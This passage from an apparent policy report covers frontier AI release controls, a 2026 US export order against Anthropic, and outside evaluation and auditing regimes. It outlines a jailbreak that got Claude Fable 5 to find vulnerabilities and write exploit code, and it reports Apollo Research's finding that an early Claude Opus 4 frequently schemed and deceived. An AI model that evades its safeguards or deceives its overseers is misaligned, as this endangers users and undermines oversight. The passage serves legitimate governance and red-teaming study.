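On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations to the programme's roughly 50 initial partners. According to Anthropic (2026), the programme now has three tiers of access, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work.

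#### A weaker public version

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that blocked high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards for Claude Mythos 5 and offered it only to a small number of trusted partners. No statute required the split, which the company attributed to the model's powerful capabilities.

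Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately gave the model's filters a safety margin by setting them to block many requests that were probably harmless. A jailbreak that got slightly past the filters would then reach only harmless material, so a user would need a much stronger one to reach anything dangerous. The drawback is that the model may refuse legitimate users' ordinary security work.

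Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. It later applied such conditions to a standing category of models. According to AWS (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is a "Covered Model", subject to additional rules on data retention, safety review and access wherever customers use it.

#### Identity checks and staged release

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives users access to stronger cybersecurity abilities only after checking their identity. No US statute requires such a programme. An identity check can deter misuse and help a company trace it, but it cannot establish what a verified person intends to do.

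OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 was closer to a government decision. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes how OpenAI first released the model only to approved customers at the government's request. OpenAI had shared the participants' names with the government and called the arrangement a "short-term step" towards broader availability. The request was not a legal order, but refusing would have been risky because the government had used its legal powers against Anthropic two weeks before the 26 June launch.

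#### Withheld weights

Withholding the weights makes all these arrangements possible. Anthropic and OpenAI choose to withhold them for their leading models. Neither the AI Act nor the three state laws impose an outright ban on publishing weights, but the Code's robustness requirement can make an open release hard to justify.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

#### From release to shutdown in three days

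President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up the voluntary testing scheme and ruled out mandatory licensing. Anthropic worked with the US government, UK AISI and private organisations to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and says it received explicit government approval to release the model.

After Fable 5's release on 9 June, researchers at Amazon reported a way around its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June to express concern, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that officials then spent 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

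At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 or to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to them, even inside the United States. The Miami Herald reports that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

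#### What the jailbreak did

Anthropic's first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic's later account added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

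Anthropic then tried to reproduce the results with other models. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the jailbreak had not exposed any abilities unique to Mythos.

The company ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. But the tests address the most important question for this order, which is what an attacker would gain from Fable 5 that was not already available. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

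#### The government's reasons

Officials gave a far more serious account. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes one as saying that the models had to remain locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

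Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and slow response, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything. The source said officials gave no details in their first call and just asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

Officials may also have acted because they suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That suspicion would explain a restriction on foreign users better than a jailbreak of the public model does, but the report of it in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) rests on one anonymous source familiar with the matter.

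In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security. He denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said it followed the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's model-testing body. But Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the original safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government has published no assessment that reconciles the two accounts.

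#### A partial return, then withdrawal

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". For a few days, approved organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while Fable 5, the version built for the public, stayed blocked for everyone.

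Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. He cited three commitments by the company:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for model releases
- to inform the government of malicious activity

Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flagged a larger number of harmless coding and debugging requests. The company passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

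The Commerce Department may reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented a customer that sued over the order, notes that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and gives no right to a hearing or appeal. Other providers cannot tell from the letter how to avoid a similar order.

#### Whether the order was lawful

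The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. These letters take effect without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires, and the department had used them before, for example to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

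The letter cited two legal powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some basis for that concern, but it knows of no precedent for using these powers to restrict every foreign person in the world.

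The main legal question is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. The user receives answers to prompts but never the weights or the code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the US Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters think the department lacks that power.

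Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines how the department might reply. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The department could argue that giving users access to a model is a release, because they can copy much of its ability by training another model on its answers. But the same rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The essay concludes that the order's legal backing "appears novel and uncertain".

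Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government, though he wrote before the letter became public. He found the government's authority plausible because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and that information might include some of a model's answers about cyberattacks. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers. The government's case is much weaker for ordinary users than for foreign employees who work directly with the weights, which both analyses treat as technology.

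No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

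### Weighing the case for limiting access

#### Time for defenders

The main argument for limiting access is that it gives people time to fix weaknesses before attackers can use the same model to find them. On the day Mythos Preview was announced, the software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, called the restriction necessary because the industry needed time to prepare. The results so far support that view, as the first partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about eight weeks, or roughly 200 per partner.

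After defenders find a flaw, someone must still write a repair, and users must install it. A provider that limits access in order to help defenders should therefore count the flaws they have repaired as well as those they have found.

Defenders also have limited time. If the lag of four to seven months that UK AISI measured for open-weight models held for Mythos Preview, they would have had until sometime between August and November 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. Anthropic's tests with Kimi K2.7 illustrate the problem, because an order to an American company does not restrict a Chinese model.

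Gating is still useful, because delaying wider access by even a few months can matter when a model finds flaws in software that millions of people use. But the provider should decide at the start what defenders need to finish before access widens, and begin with the software that would cause the most harm if attackers broke into it.

#### Concentrated access

Limiting access to a model lets the provider, and sometimes a government, decide who gets protection first. Most of Project Glasswing's launch partners were large American companies. They can secure products that billions of people use, but they also gain experience with a powerful general-purpose model before their smaller competitors can. Opening the programme to applications reduces this problem, although Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

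The government's June list also excluded Anthropic's international partners, because it approved only US organisations. Defenders in allied countries lost access to the model, while attackers could still use other models with some of the same abilities. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who called the order "an own goal" for national defence.

#### Arbitrary decisions

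The June order applied to one company, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models. CEPA objects that, within 24 hours of a corporate complaint, the government disabled a model it had reviewed before launch. Without published criteria or evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether officials acted in bad faith.

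Some commentators are less critical. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern, even if it was disproportionate, and that Europeans should not see it as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. Governments can also need to act quickly. If attackers had found a universal jailbreak that unlocked all of Mythos 5's hacking abilities, consulting the public first would have delayed the government's response far too long.

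Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It objects that this order did not come from a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A statute could allow an immediate but temporary order, then require the government to show the provider its evidence and let the provider appeal promptly. The government could still act nearly as quickly, and its orders would attract much less suspicion.

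Such a process would also need a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools allow
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily others could find or obtain it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. But a company has an interest in giving jailbreaks of its own model low scores, so a regulator would need to check the scores or have someone independent check them.

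#### Preparing for a sudden restriction

The order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to block all users because it could not tell which ones were foreign nationals. A revised privacy policy that came to light four days later allowed the company to collect images of government identity documents. Checking every user this way would make restrictions more precise but considerably reduce privacy. A provider can limit that loss of privacy by verifying only the customers who need its strongest capabilities, such as hospitals and power companies that use a model to defend their networks.

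Spencer Fane advises customers to cover government-ordered shutdowns in their contracts and to be ready to switch to another model. The provider can help by keeping an older model available as a substitute. It should also test the switch in advance, because the substitute may have different abilities and weaker safeguards.

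## Bringing in outside evaluators and auditors

A provider tests its own model, sets its own safety margin and decides whether to release the model. Outsiders can check this work in two ways. An independent external evaluator tests the model, while a compliance auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own safety framework require.

A provider can pass an audit with a weak framework. Suppose the framework promises that staff will ask every new model 50 multiple-choice biology questions and that a committee will read the score before release. If they do this, the auditor reports full compliance. An evaluator then spends a month of skilled effort testing the same model with a search tool, and finds that it can guide a novice through most of the planning for an attack. Both reports are correct, because the auditor checked only whether the provider kept its promises. A provider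 with a demanding framework can also fail its audit because it skipped a promised retest of a harmless model.

### Outside testing under the EU's Code

Appendix 3.5 of the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter, available from the European Commission, covers testing rather than auditing. Besides running their own tests, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. The Decoder reported that the Code's first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by bodies such as the AI Office and outside evaluators. The final text lets the provider choose the evaluator.

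An evaluator qualifies if they have expertise in the risk and experience testing models, keep sensitive information secure, and agree to protect the provider's commercial secrets. A university virologist who has never tested a model would not qualify alone, but could join a team that has tested them.

#### Access

The provider must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. Besides the chain of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards, Future of Life Institute (2025) lists three kinds of access:

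- logits, the scores the model gives to each possible next token
- activations, the model's internal activity as it works
- gradients, which show how a small change to the weights or the input would change the output

Access to a model's logits, activations and gradients each lets evaluators find something that its answers alone would not reveal. Logits can show that the model was almost as likely to give a dangerous answer as to refuse. Activations may contain signs that the model recognised a test, and evaluators can use gradients to search for attacks or to train the model to stop refusing.

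The Code does not specify how much access a particular test needs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The paper also found that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which makes their results less reliable. An evaluator who can only send prompts to the finished product may miss an ability that the provider's own staff would find quickly.

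#### The two exemptions

A provider can skip outside testing for a risk if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, a reference model whose risks have already been found acceptable under the Code's criteria. The new model's scores on suitable benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the reference model's. The provider must also have no reason to expect greater risk from differences in design, tools or safeguards, and must know the reference model well enough to make the comparison. In practice, it will usually compare the new model with one of its own.

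This exemption saves evaluators from repeating weeks of work on a minor update. But the provider runs the benchmarks, and quick benchmarks are the kind of test most likely to understate what a model can do. Small differences could also accumulate if each model served as the reference for the next, so a cautious provider would always compare a new model with the last one that outsiders tested.

The other exemption applies when the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator. The provider must have started looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In the worked example in the previous section, that could mean a margin larger than 40% for missed ability.

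A 20-day call followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, not counting the time needed to negotiate a contract and set up access. A provider that starts looking for evaluators when training ends will probably either delay the release or claim the exemption. An auditor should therefore check when the call opened and what terms it offered, since a call that offers little money or limited access may attract nobody.

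A provider that has not signed the Code can rely on its own testers, because Article 55 does not require outside evaluators. But the Commission can request access to the model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's AI safety law requires a large provider to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large provider, whichever is later.

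These audits examine the company, although the consultancy ML Strategies describes them as audits "of frontier AI models". The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, mainly to understand the records. If the company promises in its framework to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, the auditor has to establish that staff ran the test, that the score in the transparency report matches the logs, and that the right person saw the score before release. The Act does not require the auditor to repeat the test.

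The audit report must state whether the provider has "substantially complied". If it has not, the auditor explains each deviation and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the provider must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The provider must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years. A provider that does not get the audit done faces the Act's usual fines.

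Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. These standards are well established for financial accounts, but specialists still disagree about what good AI red-teaming involves, so the first auditors will have to work out much of the method themselves. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies consider a trial audit before the audit requirement takes effect.

#### Why California and New York have no audit

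Earlier versions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required audits. A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have made them compulsory from 2030, but legislators removed the clause shortly before passing the bill that September. New York's legislators removed the audit requirement from the RAISE Act before passing it in June 2025.

The most likely reason is political. SB 53 needed the signature of Governor Newsom, who had vetoed an earlier bill that required yearly audits, and companies were lobbying against both bills. A practical objection was that few firms had ever audited the safety of a frontier model. Illinois kept its audit requirement but gave companies and auditors about 18 months to prepare.

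Large providers in both states must still describe how they use third parties, and the states can enforce any promise of outside testing.

### Federal arrangements

#### Government testing before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after he postponed a signing ceremony because he feared a similar policy would weaken the country's technological lead. Newsday (2026) reports that the order lets the government examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Companies can decline to take part. The order also encourages companies to give early access to certain operators of critical infrastructure, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set the review period at 90 days.

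The government gets 30 calendar days, or about 21 business days, which is close to the EU Code's example of an adequate testing period. That is enough time for a familiar hacking test but far too little for a trial like the eight-week laboratory study of novices. A 90-day period would have been long enough to run such a trial, but not to complete the months of preparation it needs as well.

The government had not published the framework for these reviews by September 2026. On 9 September, a coalition of advocates wrote to the president, urging him to release it and objecting to a confidential process that gives the government priority access (ARI, 2026). Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell which abilities the government tests for or what result would worry it.

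CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing body, does much of the testing. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced on 5 May 2026, cover testing before release and allow work in classified settings, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Unlike private evaluators, government evaluators can see secret information about weapons and do not depend on the provider for their income. But they answer to politicians, and the provider may be in a dispute with the same government, as Anthropic was when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June.

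#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
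2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems found.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the administration announced no means of enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start".

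At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the companies each agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for their technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will "aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. SpaceX appears in the December list in place of xAI, its AI business.

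Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired on 31 December would have one month before the board committee met, so the committee may have little more than the company's own account to review.

The accord also leaves open who may do the work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does omit these definitions. It also lets a company choose an "auditor or evaluator". Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while auditors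 know how to examine governance and records.

A company could give its promise to hire an outside auditor legal force by writing it into the safety framework it must publish in California. It would then risk a state penalty if it broke the promise.

#### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Evaluators and compliance auditors do not necessarily judge whether the framework itself is good enough. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in July, would assign that job to licensed "independent verification organizations".

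The bill separates verification from auditing. Companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit of compliance with their own frameworks. Companies above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier. In the example of the 50 biology questions, the company would pass the audit but should fail verification.

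The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the company and the Department of Commerce at the same time, so the company could not negotiate the wording first. The company would have 14 days to describe how it would correct any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to assess whether the proposed corrections were enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model.

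The bill's standard will be hard to apply. A verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost is $100 million, which the benefits of a popular model could easily exceed. If the chance is one in 100, the expected cost is $10 billion. Nobody can yet measure such a probability precisely enough to tell these cases apart, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

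Verifiers would have a strong incentive to report problems, because the department would have to revoke the licence of any verifier whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the company failed to carry out. In return, the bill would shield verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

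#### Which arrangements bind

| Arrangement | What outsiders do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | Test the model | Signing is optional. Signatories that rely on the Code must follow it; others must show that their own methods are adequate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit the company's compliance | Binding from 2028, with fines |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Whatever the provider's framework promises | The promise binds large providers; neither law requires an audit |
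| Executive Order 14409 | Government examines the model before release | Voluntary |
| CAISI agreements | Government tests the model | No statute requires a company to enter one |
| White House accord | Auditor or evaluator assesses controls | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Auditor checks compliance; licensed verifier judges adequacy | A proposal; it would bind if enacted |

The EU therefore imposes the strongest duty to have outsiders test a model, and of the three US state laws, only Illinois's requires an audit. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that this is not enough and calls for compulsory government testing, before release, of models that define the frontier, alongside assessment by qualified third parties. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but was not among the six companies that signed the accord.

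### What outsiders add

Outside checks are most informative when their findings differ from the provider's. For example, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company, and METR concluded in a review published in November that the report had understated this acceleration. The acceleration matters because faster progress leaves less time to test models and build safeguards.

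In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR also used Anthropic's internal data to make its own estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research.

METR published the assessment on 5 November. Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing does not prove that METR's work prompted the announcement, but readers of the August report alone would have had a less accurate picture of how close the company was to the threshold.

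In 2025 Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even internally. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and said it had since largely fixed the underlying problem. The early test was useful because Anthropic could still change the model.

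Outside testing has limits too. Government and private testers had already examined Claude Fable 5 when Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that led to the June order. Outside tests can also create risks, as the incidents at Irregular showed, so a provider should check an evaluator's containment before handing over a model without safeguards.

### What makes an outside opinion independent

#### Control over evidence

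METR could estimate Anthropic's acceleration only because the company chose to share internal data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. That concern is plausible, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it.

The FRONTIER Act addresses this problem in more detail. The public version of a verifier's report would have to describe and justify each redaction, and federal or participating state officials could ask the Department of Commerce to review any redaction they thought too broad. The department could read the full text privately and would have to decide within 30 days. The verifier would also have to disclose any material limits on the information it received.

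Evaluators in any system can follow the last rule voluntarily by reporting how many days they had, which model version they tested and which requests the company refused. These details let readers judge how much a finding of no serious risk means, since evaluators could report the same finding after a week of prompting or a month with full access.

#### Who pays

Under the accord and the Illinois law, the company hires its own auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Desai describes subtler versions of the problem, in which an auditor assesses controls it helped design or agrees to a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks.

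Evidence from another industry suggests that how auditors are paid matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment in which some factories received randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the effect came from payment alone. It is also much easier to repeat a pollution measurement than an assessment of how dangerous an AI model is.

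None of the AI laws or proposals described here assigns auditors to companies at random. The FRONTIER Act would forbid a company and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bar payment that depends on the audit's result. It leaves the detailed rules for verifiers' independence to the Department of Commerce. A company could still choose among licensed verifiers, so the least demanding ones might attract the most business. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on this market and on verifiers' independence from the industry.

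Some evaluators avoid the problem by taking no fee. METR has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access to their models. Such evaluators still face pressure, because one that embarrasses a company may lose access to its next model.

### Legal risks for testers

An evaluator hired by a provider has permission to attack the model. Independent researchers may examine areas the provider would rather leave unexamined, but they often lack this permission, and the law can deter them in several ways.

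AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid users to get around safeguards, which red-teamers have to do. The company can close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that this discourages good-faith research. They asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who follow reasonable rules, and to stop suspending their accounts.

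The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 make unauthorised access to computers a crime. Testers who send prompts through their own accounts are unlikely to break these laws, but the risk grows if an attack exposes other users' data or reaches a connected system. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, however, and because the policy concerns security flaws, it may not protect someone who tests whether a model helps with biological weapons.

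Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design can be secret from the moment anyone produces it. A private tester without clearance may be unable to obtain the answers needed to score a test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge, or to keep a model's answer if it is correct. Such testing depends on government specialists, which is one reason the classified work in CAISI's agreements matters. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on these tests since 2024.

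Producing or possessing sexual images of children is a crime, even when done to test a model. Testers therefore use proxies, such as checking separately whether a model will produce sexual images of adults and non-sexual images of children. A model that can do both can probably combine them, but the proxies do not measure how well its safeguards prevent that.

#### Protection under Measure 3.5

Measure 3.5 of the EU's Code protects testers after a model's release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions on the market, to the versions with the fewest safeguards, and to these versions' chains of thought where available. They must also publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. The exemption for similarly safe models applies too. METR's example framework also lists independent external assessors as part of monitoring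 after release.

Signatories may not take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, which rules out both lawsuits and account closures. In exchange, evaluators must not:

- deliberately disrupt the service without permission
- deliberately access or misuse confidential user data in breach of EU law
- deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public
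- use their findings to threaten the company or others

Evaluators must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing weaknesses. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. Without the evaluators' permission, it also may not train its models on their prompts or the answers. This keeps the test useful, because a model trained on the questions could pass without being any safer.

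The protection is considerable, but it covers only independent evaluators, not every user who tries a jailbreak, and applies only to companies that follow the Code. A company's promise not to sue cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Testers may also be unable to enforce the promise in court, since the company makes it under a regulatory code rather than in a contract with them.

#### Britain's authorised testers

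Testing for illegal imagery needs an exception in criminal law. In November 2025 the British government proposed one in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI companies and child-protection organisations to check whether a model can produce sexual images of children, without the testers committing an offence. Testers could also check safeguards against extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

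By then, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and has them removed, had recorded 426 reports of AI-generated abuse images in 2025, up from 199 the year before. Until then, developers could generally act only after someone had made and shared the images, because testing the model beforehand risked breaking the same law.

The exception depends on authorisation, so a researcher who tests a model without it can still be prosecuted, whatever their purpose. The exception also does not protect anyone from another country's laws, so a provider that wants a British charity to test a model on American servers would need legal advice in both countries. Before testing starts, the provider should check the current legislation and obtain written proof that the authorisation covers the testers, material and methods involved.

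## Reporting results and answering the regulator

After deciding to release a model, a provider has to show others how it reached the decision. In the EU, it gives most of the evidence to the AI Office in confidence. In California, New York and Illinois, it publishes most of the evidence on its website, in much less detail.

| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU safety framework | Signatories of the Code of Practice | AI Office, unredacted | Within five business days of confirming it |
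| EU Model Report | Signatories of the Code of Practice | AI Office, unredacted | By the day the model goes on the market |
| State safety framework | Large providers | The public | Once the duty applies, with a yearly review |
| State transparency report | All providers of frontier models | The public | Before or at release |
| State summary of risks from internal use | Large providers | State authorities | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

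A provider that has not signed the Code must still document its adversarial testing under Article 55, and the AI Office can ask to see the documentation.

### The Model Report

The safety and security chapter of the Code, available from the European Commission, requires a separate report for each model, though one report can cover several models that make sense only together. Besides the provider's reasons for going ahead, the model's intended behaviour and the limits of every safeguard, it must contain:

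- all evaluation results that bear on the risks, with the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation methods and any comparison with human performance
- an estimate of each risk with the safeguards in place, set beside the risk from the fully elicited model
- available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for having used no outside evaluator
- an outline of how the provider means to develop the model over the next six months

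The second item is especially useful to a regulator. If the two estimates are far apart, the case for release depends on the safeguards, so the AI Office knows to examine those first.

The provider must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents it from choosing flattering ones, but five samples can easily miss a fault. Suppose that in 10% of runs the model refused a task and the scorers counted the refusal as inability. The chance that at least one of five samples reveals this is:

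1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

If the fault affects 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it falls to about 5%, and the office would need about 300 samples to raise that chance to 95%. The Code allows the office to ask for a sufficiently large number of samples. The provider must also hand over any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, even if the random sample doesn't include it.

The AI Office does not approve models in advance. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so the office may first read it after people have started using the model. A provider acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days later if it immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. Only national security law can justify redactions.

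The provider must update the report when something materially undermines its case, such as a serious incident, a near miss, new tools or a large increase in the computation available to the model. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months unless, for example, nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model will replace them within a month. Each update needs a log of what changed and why.

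The Code also calls for providers to report developments that affect more than one model. One of its examples is a chain of thought that people find harder to read.

The Code expects a senior executive to oversee risk management without also running research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for dividing risk management roles.

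### What the states receive

The state documents are shorter and mostly public. Under California's SB 53, a large provider that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as its security concerns allow. It must also keep the full text for five years.

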